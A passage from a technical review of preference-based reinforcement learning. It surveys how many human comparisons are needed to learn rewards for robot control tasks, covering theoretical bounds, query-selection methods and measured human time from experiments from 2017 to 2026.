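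The number of actions doesn't appear in this calculation, so the estimate is the same for a robot with three possible actions and for the seven-jointed arm. Learning the best action directly takes more information when there are more actions. Picking one of 10 million torque combinations takes at least 23 bits in one state, and another 23 in the next unless the best actions in the two states are related.

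The estimate is optimistic. It assumes that every question splits the remaining possibilities in half, but the answer to a comparison of two random clips is often obvious. It also assumes that the agent can produce the trajectories needed for questions that split the possibilities evenly, and that the 20 features cover everything the judge cares about. Finally, it keeps the error rate at 10% however similar the two options are, while in the Bradley–Terry model the answers to close comparisons are nearly random. If the judge picks the better option only 55% of the time, each answer provides less than 0.01 bits of information, and it takes more than 70 such answers to provide as much as one that is 90% reliable.

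But the estimate may also be too high, since a good policy doesn't always need an accurate reward. By the same formula, determining the 300 weights in the acrobot experiment would take about 1,300 answers, even if all were correct, yet the method did well with 16.

### What takes the place of the number of actions

Theorists have studied the harder problem in which the agent also has to explore an unknown environment. In 2020, Xu, Wang and colleagues proved the first general bounds on how many comparisons this takes, in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*. Their method works backwards from the last step and compares actions in pairs to find the best one in each state. For each pair, the agent takes one action and follows the best policy found so far to the end, then does the same with the other action, and the judge compares the two trajectories. To get to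 a state where it needs more comparisons, the agent trains on an artificial reward for reaching that state.

With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the number of comparisons grows as $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable shortfall from the best expected return on a scale from 0 to 1. A variant needs less interaction with the environment but more comparisons, by a factor of about $S/H$. Any method needs at least order $SA/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons on some problems of this kind. For 10 million torque combinations in a single state and a shortfall of 0.1, even that lower limit is around a billion comparisons, and for continuous actions it is infinite. The limit is this high because the theorem assumes the reward is a table of unrelated entries, so a comparison involving one torque gives no information about a slightly larger one.

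The theorem also assumes that a better policy wins more than half of its comparisons, by a margin at least proportional to its lead in expected return. This assumption can fail even when the judge never makes a mistake. Xu and colleagues imagine a risky policy that earns 1 in a tenth of its episodes and nothing in the rest, and a steady policy that always earns 0.01. The risky policy has ten times the expected return, but a perfect judge prefers its trajectory only 10% of the time. They also prove that three policies can beat one another in a cycle, even though the judge ranks all trajectories consistently.

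Wang and colleagues obtained a more general result by leaving the reinforcement learning algorithm as it is and placing an interface between it and the judge. The interface keeps the set of all reward functions that still fit the answers, and works as follows:

1. The learning algorithm requests the reward for a trajectory.
2. If the remaining reward functions nearly agree on how that trajectory compares with a fixed reference trajectory, the interface returns the difference and the judge has nothing to do.
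3. Otherwise the judge compares the two trajectories many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a difference in reward, returns it, and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

The agent needs no more practice than it would with a known reward, and practising for longer doesn't require more comparisons. The bound on comparisons depends on the eluder dimension of the set of possible reward functions. This is roughly the length of the longest list of trajectories in which, for each trajectory, two possible reward functions nearly agree on all the earlier ones but differ on that one. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, the dimension is about $d$, however many actions there are. If the reward is a table with a separate, unrelated entry for each combination of $S$ states and $A$ actions, the dimension is about $SA$, and the bound grows with $S^2A^2$.

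Wang and colleagues say that using preferences requires little or nothing extra, but this refers mainly to the agent's practice. The bound on comparisons also contains a factor $1/\alpha^2$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into answer probabilities. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and a trajectory has ten steps, two totals can differ by 10. For the Bradley–Terry model, $1/\alpha^2$ is then about 490 million. At a difference of 10, the better trajectory is preferred 99.995% of the time, so distinguishing a difference of 10 from a difference of 9 takes an enormous number of repetitions. This is a worst case, because a sensible program would compare trajectories with closer totals. But the proof also assumes that repeated answers are independent, and a person who sees the same pair of clips a hundred times will probably repeat the first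 answer.

The designer also has to supply the exact response curve and a set of reward functions that contains the true one. Wang and colleagues prove that if the designer leaves even two candidates for the curve, the answers may not determine the best policy. The same is true if the judge never makes mistakes, like the doctor who always prefers survival.

In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) learn a preference function over pairs of trajectories instead of a reward, together with a model of the environment. They define a policy's shortfall as the amount by which the best policy's win rate against it exceeds 50%. The total shortfall over $K$ episodes grows only as $\sqrt{K}$, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero. The multiplier on $\sqrt{K}$ depends on the eluder dimension and on how many functions it takes to approximate every candidate closely, but not on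 the number of states or actions.

For preferences that are linear in $d$ known features, the average shortfall is about $d/\sqrt{K}$, and Chen and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case. With 20 features, reaching a shortfall of 0.1 takes $(20/0.1)^2$ = 40,000 comparisons, ignoring constants, logarithms and the cost of learning how the environment works. This is far more than 155, largely because the worst-case comparisons are near-ties, whose answers carry very little information. The method is also impractical to run, because in every episode it has to search all the policies that no other policy clearly beats.

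In these results the number of actions disappears because the designer has supplied features or a set of functions that connect one action to another. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, make the connection with a kernel, a formula for how similar two combinations of state and action are. They assume that the reward and the workings of the environment are smooth in the sense of a known kernel, and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. In each round the agent produces two trajectories from the same starting state and receives one answer. The average loss after $K$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as $K^{-x}$, ignoring logarithms, with

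$$x = \frac{(\beta-1)^2}{2\beta(\beta+1)}, \qquad \beta = 1 + \frac{2\nu}{d}$$

Here $\nu$ measures smoothness and $d$ is the combined dimension of the state and action. Smoothness relative to dimension replaces the number of actions.

This covers continuous torques, and the algorithm runs in a reasonable time as $K$ grows, but the guarantee weakens quickly in high dimensions. At the common setting $\nu = 2.5$, with one number for the state and one for the action, halving the guaranteed loss takes about 33 times as many comparisons. For the seven-jointed arm, with seven torques, seven positions and seven speeds, it takes about $10^{29}$ times as many. Real tasks may be much easier than the guarantee implies, and Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better bound is possible. But smoothness alone evidently doesn't make it practical to learn a reward over 21 dimensions. Either the designer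 has to know something more specific about the task, or the program has to avoid learning most of the reward.

### Asking only what can change the decision

Regan and Boutilier used the second approach in 2009. Their program starts with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each state and action, and the questions end once the remaining uncertainty no longer affects which policy to use.

For example, suppose a courier robot visits one of three depots each day. The designer knows only that a visit is worth between 4 and 6 at depot A, between 0 and 10 at B, and between −20 and 3 at C. The regret of a policy is how much it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward. Always visiting A has a maximum regret of 6, which occurs if A is worth 4 and B is worth 10. Always visiting B also has a maximum regret of 6, which occurs if A is worth 6 and B is worth 0. Tossing a fair coin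 to choose between A and B has a maximum regret of 3. This is the minimax-regret policy, the one whose maximum regret is smallest.

Most earlier work on uncertain models used a different criterion, maximin, which picks the policy with the best worst-case reward. Here that means always visiting A, which guarantees a reward of 4. Regan and Boutilier consider maximin too conservative because it penalizes a policy for doing badly even when every other policy would do just as badly.

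The program narrows the ranges with bound queries of the form "Is the reward for this action in this state at least $b$?" Because $b$ is halfway between the current bounds, either answer cuts the range in half. The person doesn't have to think of rewards as numbers, since the question can be posed as a choice between getting an outcome for certain and a gamble between a very good and a very bad one.

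Regan and Boutilier compared two rules for choosing which entry to ask about. "Halve largest gap" selects the entry with the widest range. In the example that is C, but asking about C is useless because C is worse than A whatever the answer. "Current solution" multiplies the width of each entry's range by how often the robot would be in that situation. It calculates this product for both the minimax-regret policy and the rival policy that could outperform it by the most, then uses the larger one. Neither policy ever visits C, so the rule selects B, and the question is whether B is worth at least 5. Either answer reduces the maximum regret from 3 to about 0.86.

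They tested the rules on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions each, so the reward had 50 entries. With the current-solution rule, the maximum regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 queries on average, which proves that the policy was optimal. Fewer than 50 queries were enough to find a nearly optimal policy, and the rest were needed to prove it. At the end, the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total length, because most entries had received no queries and a few important ones had received up to eight. Halving the largest gap narrowed the ranges much further, to 15.6% of their original length, but reduced regret more slowly.

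The other test used a computing centre that shares three units of resource between two servers as demand changes. The reward had 900 entries, and each answer took a lot of computation because a server had to run its own optimisation and simulation to produce it. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 queries. On average, the program queried only 106.5 different entries, or 12%. When it used maximin policies to choose the queries, it queried 68%.

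These experiments are good evidence that much of a reward function never needs to be specified. In the earlier example, nobody has to decide how bad depot C is. This removes work rather than just moving it elsewhere, but only while the environment stays the same. If A and B close, the value of C matters, and the program has almost no information about it. A reward elicited this way therefore lacks one of the usual advantages of rewards, that they carry over to new situations.

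The method also needs a complete model of which actions lead to which states, initial bounds for every entry and answers without mistakes. It takes a lot of computation too. The exact version has a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, and Regan and Boutilier found it feasible only for small problems. An approximation took under three seconds per query in the server task, with an average error well below 10%. But it can underestimate the maximum regret, so a result of zero no longer proves that the policy is optimal. In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, they later shortened the questioning for rewards that are sums of separate attributes, because these have fewer unknowns.

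### Choosing questions for continuous tasks

With continuous torques there is no finite table of entries to bound, but a program can still keep track of which rewards fit the answers and choose trajectories to compare accordingly. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, did this for policies represented by small neural networks. Each time, the judge compares a new trajectory $u$ with the best one so far, $u^*$. The program looks for the new trajectory with the highest expected utility of selection,

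$$\mathrm{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\max(w \cdot u,\; w \cdot u^*)\big]$$

where the average is over all lists of weights $w$ that fit the answers so far. Suppose the best trajectory so far is worth 6, and a new one is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. The new one is worth only 5 on average, but the judge will keep whichever is better, so its expected utility of selection is (10 + 6)/2 = 8. A safe candidate that is certainly worth 7 scores only 7. The rule therefore favours questions that might uncover something much better, and spends little effort on finding out exactly how bad the bad options are.

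Averaging over all weights is too slow when there are many dimensions, so Akrour and colleagues replace the average with two representative lists of weights, one for each possible answer, and estimate how likely each answer is. Their program also builds its own features by grouping the agent's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describing a trajectory by the share of time it spends in each.

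*APRIL* was also tested on the cancer task, this time with a continuous dose, treatment over 12 months and a policy network of 397 parameters. After about 15 comparisons, it caught up with a method that had started from an expert's demonstration of good treatment. Fifteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 32,768 possibilities, so they can't have determined the reward in any detail, but they were enough to find a good policy. However, the answers came from a scripted teacher that preferred the lower sum of final tumour size and toxicity, so the difficult trade-off between the two had been set at one to one before the first question.

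Another approach is to ask the question whose answer should reveal the most about the reward. For a query $q$, the expected information gain is

$$I(q) = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid R)\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy and the average is over the reward functions $R$ that remain plausible. The first term is high when the program can't predict the answer. The second subtracts the part of that uncertainty that would remain even if the reward were known, because the judge has no clear preference.

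For example, suppose two reward functions are equally plausible. If one predicts that the judge will choose clip $A$ with probability 90% and the other predicts 10%, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both predict 50%, the answer is just as uncertain, but the gain is zero. The extreme case is comparing a clip with itself, which a rule based only on how unpredictable the answer is would rate as highly as any other question.

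*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) combined information gain with a Gaussian process, a flexible model that estimates the reward and its uncertainty at every point. Ten people taught a robot arm, which controlled only the speed and angle of its shot, to play a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person privately scored the targets from 2 to 9. Each method was limited to 15 questions. The table shows how often the learned reward predicted the person's answers to new questions, and how the person rated the robot's final shot from 1 to 9.

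| Form of reward | Choice of questions | Correct predictions | Rating of final shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum | Information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

Well-chosen questions helped when the reward had a suitable form, but they couldn't make up for an unsuitable one. A weighted sum with well-chosen questions produced a worse final shot than a Gaussian process with random questions. A weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest at an extreme, so it can't represent a favourite target in the middle, and the program kept choosing questions about shots at the edges. The Gaussian process avoids this mistake, but Bıyık and colleagues note that it becomes slow with many features and that someone still has to design them.

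For rewards represented by neural networks, the usual method, ensemble disagreement, is to train several networks on the same answers and ask about the pair of clips on which their predictions differ most. This is simple, but every network must be retrained as answers arrive. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses a single network and lets its parameters vary only along a few directions. The uncertainty about those directions is updated after each answer without reprocessing earlier ones. The program can then generate as many plausible reward functions as it needs to calculate the information gain. In continuous control tasks, this was much faster than ensembles and needed no more comparisons.

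When each question depends on the previous answer, the person has to wait for the program to choose the next one. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates choosing questions from answering them. The agent first collects many pairs of trajectories without asking any questions. The program then uses D-optimal design, a statistical technique for designing experiments, to choose a set of comparisons that together leave as little uncertainty as possible about the reward's weights. Several people can answer these questions at the same time.

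### When random questions do about as well

Choosing questions by a rule doesn't always beat choosing them at random. Akrour and colleagues tested their rule on artificial problems with 10 to 100 dimensions and found that its advantage over random choice disappeared as the number of dimensions grew. This may be partly because their approximation gets worse in high dimensions, which makes the program's estimate of its own uncertainty less accurate.

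When the reward is a neural network, a rule for selecting questions also depends on a good estimate of the program's uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik note that dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network and takes less computation than an ensemble, can estimate this uncertainty poorly.

Random questions also do well when the trajectories are already varied. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) train robots in simulation to balance the conflicting aims of several teachers. Before anyone answers a question, the agent explores by seeking states unlike those it has visited. The program then picks pairs at random from this experience. Picking the pairs whose answers were hardest to predict improved results only modestly.

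Results for language models are mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that random selection is hard to improve on when models are trained with direct preference optimisation. It compared random pairs with an equal number of pairs chosen first by the model's uncertainty and then by the difference in reward between the responses. One possible explanation is that a strong model's own responses already make useful comparisons, which leaves little for a selection rule to improve. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) is more favourable to active selection. It trained rewards on batches of 50 chosen comparisons and used them to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Its selection rule led to better picks than the alternatives, though the improvement over D-optimal design was smaller than the improvement over selective sampling, a simpler method.

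The size of the advantage also depends on how the experimenter tests the learned reward. In simulated driving, Bıyık and colleagues generated trajectories from random actions, and in most of them the car only moved slightly forwards and backwards. They therefore tested on a varied set of trajectories, so that rare but important behaviour counted as much as common behaviour. They warn that with a less selective test, random questions can look as good as chosen ones, or better, because most random questions are about the same uneventful driving that makes up most of the test.

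## What human comparisons have cost in continuous control

The number of questions matters mainly because people need time to answer them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) provided the first good measurement of that time for robots with continuous actions. Earlier experiments had used small continuous problems with about four degrees of freedom, whereas the 2017 team trained deep neural networks to control simulated robots with dozens. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's experience.

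### The 2017 experiments

The experiments used eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant" move to the right. On most of them, the judges were contractors who were unfamiliar with the tasks and the algorithm. They watched pairs of 1.5-second clips and pressed a key to choose the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell". Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average, so the 700 answers used in each run with human judges took about 35 to 58 minutes.

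For comparison, the team trained agents on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, as measured by the benchmark's own reward function. Other agents learned directly from the true reward. With 700 scripted answers, the method nearly matched those agents on all eight tasks, and with 1,400 it slightly outperformed them. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be better shaped, because it gives credit to any behaviour that usually leads to high reward.

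Human answers ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, depending on the task, except on the ant task, where they were more useful. But the human results come from one run per task, while the scripted results are averages of five runs, and a team member made the comparisons for two tasks because time was short.

The contractors followed written instructions about what counted as good movement. For the ant, standing upright came first, then the height of the body if the robot wasn't upright, with speed to the right as a tie-breaker. For the hopper, movement to the right came first and height broke ties. The 35 to 58 minutes therefore cover only applying a written rule. The rule also seems to explain why people did better on the ant task. The true reward had a similar bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

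Video also limits what a judge can compare. The original rewards penalised large torques, which nobody can see in a clip, so the team removed that penalty. A designer who cares about energy use or motor wear would have to add it back by hand. Some tasks normally end the episode when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about the task even without a reward. The team replaced this rule with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from comparisons.

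The backflip had no true reward to compare with. Members of the team answered 900 queries in under an hour, and the hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. With 800 answers, a simulated running robot learned to move forward on one leg. These tasks are better than the eight standard ones for testing whether comparisons can replace a reward that nobody knows how to write. However, the people who judged the behavior had invented the method, and the evidence of success is a set of videos.

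On seven Atari games, which have discrete actions, the results were more mixed. The human runs used 5,500 answers per game. The team estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Agents trained on human answers usually did as well as agents trained by the scripted teacher or slightly worse, often matching those trained on 40% fewer scripted answers. In Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human answers, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, agents trained on human answers did better than agents trained on the true reward. An agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, but the contractors rewarded any progress towards passing one. In both Enduro and the ant task, people seem to have helped by providing the intermediate guidance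 that designers otherwise add through reward shaping.

### Which parts of the method mattered

The team also removed parts of the method one at a time, using scripted answers in place of human ones. Asking all the questions at the start of training worked badly. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned not to lose points but never learned to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. A person therefore has to be available throughout training, which a count of answers doesn't show.

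Comparing clips worked much better than comparing single moments. Longer clips provided more information per answer but less per second of video. People needed a little time to understand even a short clip, and beyond that their time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The team looked for the shortest clips for which this held. The experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as those of Akrour and colleagues, who showed whole trajectories, but less than ten times as much human time.

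Surprisingly, the program did much worse on the robot tasks when it learned from the exact total reward of each clip instead of from comparisons, probably because the totals varied so enormously in size that the network had trouble fitting them. Comparisons may therefore be useful even when the exact rewards are available. Using ensemble disagreement to choose which comparisons to request made performance worse on some tasks.

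### From 700 answers to 50

Most later work has tried to learn more from each answer, or label, as this literature calls it. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, started with the problem that an untrained robot moves at random, so the first clips are hard to judge and the answers carry little information. In PEBBLE, as in the later *LEMUR*, the robot first explores by seeking unfamiliar states. For each state $s$ it earns an artificial reward

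$$r(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest of the states it has already visited. The judge then gets more varied clips. PEBBLE also reuses the agent's old experience, with recalculated rewards, whereas the 2017 method had used only recent experience. The team also used live human answers to teach behaviours that are hard to specify with a standard reward function.

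Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, found another use for past experience, most of which never appears in a comparison but still shows what each action leads to. Their network learns a compressed description of each state and action from which it can predict the next state, and a simple layer turns this description into a reward. Actions with similar outcomes should then get similar rewards, so each human answer applies to more situations.

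The table shows performance as a percentage of the performance reached by training on the true reward, averaged over training and over ten runs. The two versions of the new method differ in how they train the prediction.

| Task | Scripted answers | PEBBLE alone | With prediction, version 1 | With prediction, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walking | 50 | 38% | 65% | 83% |
| | 500 | 56% | 110% | 110% |
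| Two-legged walking | 50 | 21% | 66% | 62% |
| | 500 | 74% | 86% | 90% |
| Running | 50 | 35% | 63% | 70% |
| | 500 | 86% | 88% | 94% |
| Pressing a button | 2,500 | 37% | failed | 49% |
| | 10,000 | 66% | failed | 65% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 2,500 | 15% | failed | 21% |
| | 10,000 | 28% | failed | 47% |

With 50 answers, the method reached 83% and 66% of true-reward performance on the two walking tasks, compared with 38% and 21% without the prediction. The 83% and 66% come from different versions of the method, though either version alone is far ahead of PEBBLE. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 10 to 26 percentage points for these four figures.

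In a later paper, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, describe the improvement as a tenfold saving in answers. That holds for four-legged walking, where 50 answers with the prediction beat 500 without it. On the other two movement tasks, 50 answers fell somewhat short of PEBBLE's result with 500. (A table in the later paper prints the 83% under a rival method, but its text and the earlier table both credit it to theirs.)

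The saving is much smaller for the robot arm. At 3 to 5 seconds each, 10,000 answers would take a person 8 to 14 hours, and even with that many, the arm performed less than half as well on the sweeping task as it did when trained on the true reward. Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that more complex tasks still need many answers. They attribute the smaller gains partly to the similarity of observations in these tasks, which leaves less to learn from predicting the next one.

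Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, corrected two errors that get worse when answers are scarce. The first is the unlimited reward difference that the Bradley–Terry model favours when a judge always prefers one clip to another. It makes the program far too confident about the few pairs it has seen. STAR treats each answer as if it had a small probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The best-fitting difference is then

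$$\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

which is about 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The designer has to choose $\varepsilon$, and tasks with fewer answers tended to need a larger value. The other error is that agents overestimate the value of actions they have hardly tried. STAR makes a more cautious estimate from recorded actions only and keeps the policy close to what that estimate recommends. On the running task, it overestimated values by 7%, compared with 25% and 32% for two earlier methods.

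With 100 scripted answers, STAR reached 96% of the best performance on the running task. The sweeping task still took 4,000 answers to reach a success rate of 81%, which fell to 42% without the two corrections.

Bai and colleagues also used human comparisons, taken from an earlier study, to train agents on recorded data from simulated hoppers and walkers. These agents averaged 91.5, against 90.3 for a similar algorithm trained with the true reward. On two other groups of tasks, agents trained with human comparisons scored within two points of those trained with the true reward. This is good evidence that human comparisons can replace the reward when the recordings already exist.

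In a separate demonstration, four simulated robots each learned a new skill, such as a backflip, from 50 human answers, which would take about three minutes to give at the 2017 pace. The 2017 result used 900 answers, but both results are videos with no common measure of success, so the difference may not be an eighteenfold saving.

*OPRIDE* (2026), which selects its questions from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, reports some of the lowest comparison counts so far. On a simulated hammering task, plain imitation of the recordings scored 13. Ten scripted answers raised the score to 50, twenty to 76, and a hundred only to 80. In a separate Atari test, 15 people supplied the comparisons and the method kept its advantage.

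These low counts leave out the work of making the recordings. *UBP2* (2026) notes that earlier methods used human demonstrations, previously collected data or reward models trained on similar tasks to reduce the number of answers they needed, and its own method uses none of these.

Counts also don't measure how long each answer takes. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) therefore compares types of feedback by minutes of human time, based on the measured average time per query. A comparison takes longer than the simpler labels it was tested against, but after 20 minutes of feedback the methods that used comparisons performed considerably better. But comparisons alone had no obvious effect on safety. After 40 minutes, only the method that also collected people's justifications stood out.

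### What scripted teachers can and can't measure

Scripted teachers gave the 50 answers for walking, the 100 for running and the 10 for hammering. A scripted teacher compares two clips by adding up a hand-written reward over each, so these results are awkward evidence for a method that is supposed to replace such rewards.

The rewards in the benchmark tasks were also easy to learn. Christiano and colleagues note that the rewards for all eight of their robot tasks are second-degree polynomials of the input features, and that a simpler method could have learned them. None of these tasks requires a judgement like weighing toxicity against tumour size in the cancer task.

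A true reward also helps in choosing settings. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tuned each algorithm separately for every task. Someone with a new task and no reward function would have to judge each setting by watching the robot.

*B-Pref* is a benchmark that tries to make scripted teachers more like people. It has two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, and compares a perfect teacher with five imperfect ones:

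- The stochastic teacher answers at random with the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model, so it is often wrong about close pairs.
- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- The skipping teacher refuses to answer if neither clip contains enough reward.
- The equal teacher declares a tie if the totals are close.
- The myopic teacher gives each step only 0.9 times the weight of the next one. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about two-thirds of the total weight.

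Ties and skipped questions did little harm, and on four-legged walking they produced better results than perfect answers. Wrong answers did more harm, and both PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method often performed poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. Learning to predict the next state helped here as well. In the later experiments by Metcalf and colleagues, which included several of these teachers, the better version averaged 68% of true-reward performance, against 53% for PEBBLE alone.

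These simulated errors are still fairly easy for the algorithms to handle. Random mistakes cancel out if there are enough answers, but a person who has misunderstood the task will keep making the same mistake. The stochastic teacher's reliability also depends on the scale of the hand-written reward, so doubling every reward makes the teacher more reliable even though the task hasn't changed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that none of their teachers may model a real person exactly, and they test only one kind of error at a time. Researchers still use the approach. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates several users with different preferences and changes 16% or 28% of the labels using noise adapted from *B-Pref*.

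A good reason to use scripted teachers is that testing every algorithm on people would take too long. Two algorithms, four tasks, six teachers and ten runs of each combination make 480 training runs. If each run needed 700 human answers, people would spend 280 to 467 hours on a single set of results. A known reward also lets researchers score the finished policy exactly, which they can't do with a person's true reward because nobody can look it up. On this view, the tests measure only how efficiently a program learns from answers that follow some reward function, so it doesn't matter that someone has already written the function down.

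This defence seems right, but it means the counts can't show how much work it takes to specify a new task. They may still be a reasonable guide to how many answers people would need to give on similar tasks. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one method with both kinds of teacher on seven simulated datasets. The average score was 78.6 with scripted answers and 75.5 with human ones. Four people with no background in robotics judged the robot-arm tasks, where the scores hardly changed. The largest drop, from 108 to 91, was on one of the walking datasets. In all of these tasks, though, it is fairly obvious what the robot should do.

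### People judging real robots

A real robot can't practise for as long as a simulated one, and household tasks can partly succeed in more ways. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studied both problems with a real Franka arm that had to set a table, put toast on a plate with a spatula, fold a pair of shorts and place a cube in a chosen bowl.

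Judges watched pairs of full recordings and compared them on several criteria, such as speed, smoothness and hygiene. For the toast task, the judges named the criteria themselves, using 41 labels. For the other tasks, the researchers set the criteria in advance. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, learned to score a recording on any named criterion. The policy then learned to act according to a list of target scores, so someone could request a fast, careful run by setting high targets for speed and care.

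For the main alternative, the team used the same kind of policy but asked only which recording was better overall. To make the comparison fair, they collected about as many overall answers as answers on separate criteria, except for the shorts, where this would have cost too much. Each success rate comes from 20 runs.

| Task | Pairs compared by criteria | Success with separate criteria | Success with overall preference | Success with plain imitation |
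|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 325 | 94% | 77% | 68% |
| Plating toast | 295 | 70% | 10% | 15% |
| Folding shorts | 239 | 55% | 30% | 10% |
| Cube into bowl | 250 | 81% | 19% | 33% |
| Average | | 75% | 34% | 31% |

Overall preferences, which nearly all the work above relies on, did hardly better than plain imitation and slightly worse than imitation that also copied the robot's own successful runs, a method that averaged 37% success. Torne and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous questions. For example, in one recording the robot picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. It isn't clear which is better overall, so the answers are noisy. The contractors in 2017 worked from written priorities and tie-breakers that settled such conflicts. Overall preferences did much better on a simulated task of putting two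 objects away, with 73–79% success against 84% for separate criteria, so simulation results may be a poor guide to their value on a real robot.

Asking about separate criteria also saved time. An overall preference took 1.85 times as long as the average answer about one criterion, because a judge who has already watched a pair of recordings can answer further questions about it quickly. In the toast task, judges gave about five answers per pair, so each pair took roughly 5/1.85 = 2.7 times as long as one overall comparison. The 295 pairs therefore took about as long as 800 overall comparisons, while the alternative used 1,492.

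Besides human judgement, the method used 100 to 148 initial demonstrations for three of the tasks, and 128 to 400 further runs of the arm per task to provide recordings. Someone also still has to set the trade-off between the criteria by choosing target scores when the robot is in use.

*Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Moletta, Welle and Kragic, 2026) describes two robot arms that learned to fold garments in a particular style from preferences expressed as demonstrations instead of answers. Each style required 60 demonstrations of the wanted fold and 60 of an unwanted one, plus 100 of a third style to train the initial policy. Demonstrations lasted 24 to 29 seconds on average, so all 220 took 88 to 106 minutes, not counting the time spent laying out the garment again. That is more than the 35 to 58 minutes of judging in 2017, and it requires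 someone who can operate the arms remotely.

The team scored each of 1,170 runs by the share of folding steps the robot performed correctly. Their best method averaged 0.76 on trousers, 0.70 on sleeves and 0.61 on T-shirts. A policy that only imitated the desired folds averaged 0.61, 0.57 and 0.51. Individual runs varied widely, and each average covers just 30 runs. The extra 60 demonstrations are worth using mainly when they already exist, for instance because the robot previously learned to fold the same garment for someone with different preferences.

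## What the designer still has to specify

The human time reported above starts when the first pair of clips appears. By then the designer has decided what the learned reward can depend on, how long the clips are, what instructions the judges get, when an episode ends and how the program will interpret an answer. Changing any of these can change the trained behaviour, even if the judges' values stay the same.

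### Features and network inputs

If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, the comparisons only set the weights. Someone has to choose the features first, which usually takes expert knowledge. Wirth and colleagues call this "shifting the problem to the user". Suppose a household robot's features are its speed, its energy use and its distance from the goal. Two runs that differ only in how close the gripper passes to a child's face will get the same score whatever the weights are, so no number of comparisons can teach the robot to avoid the more dangerous run.

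One chess program in their survey learned from the annotations in databases of professional games. It scored each position using 15 hand-made features and chose the move that led to the highest score. It played almost as well as a program with a near-optimal handcrafted scoring function, but the best results took 2.12 million preferences. By the bit-counting estimate above, about 61 perfectly informative answers could determine 15 weights to within 3 degrees. Much of the gap probably comes from annotators' mistakes and from comparisons with obvious answers. The features may also contribute, because an annotation made for a reason they don't capture has the same effect on the fit as a mistake. The project therefore needed both an expert's choice of features and millions of answers. Wirth and colleagues recommend the approach mainly for finding a first solution that other methods can refine.

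Deep networks need fewer hand-made features but more preferences from people. According to the survey, typical methods needed 5 to 40 preferences to find an optimal policy on small, classic control problems, while the deep networks of Christiano and colleagues needed several hundred on simulated robots. The robots were also harder to control, so the features alone don't explain the difference. But we should still expect a trade-off, because a short list of features rules out most possible reward functions in advance, and without it the preferences have to rule them out. The later method of learning to predict the next state, described above, reduces the number of preferences needed by getting its features from unlabelled experience. Those features may still miss things that matter to a person but hardly affect the prediction, such as a small scratch on a table.

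A deep network also can't use information that isn't in its inputs. In the 2017 Atari experiments, the learned reward depended on the four most recent frames. Four frames show which way a ball is moving, but not whether the agent has been in the same room before, so this reward can't penalize going back. Inputs can also include information that the reward shouldn't depend on. Atari games display the score, and a network could have learned to read it, so the team covered it with a black rectangle. They also hid the count of enemy ships in one game and the speedometer in another.

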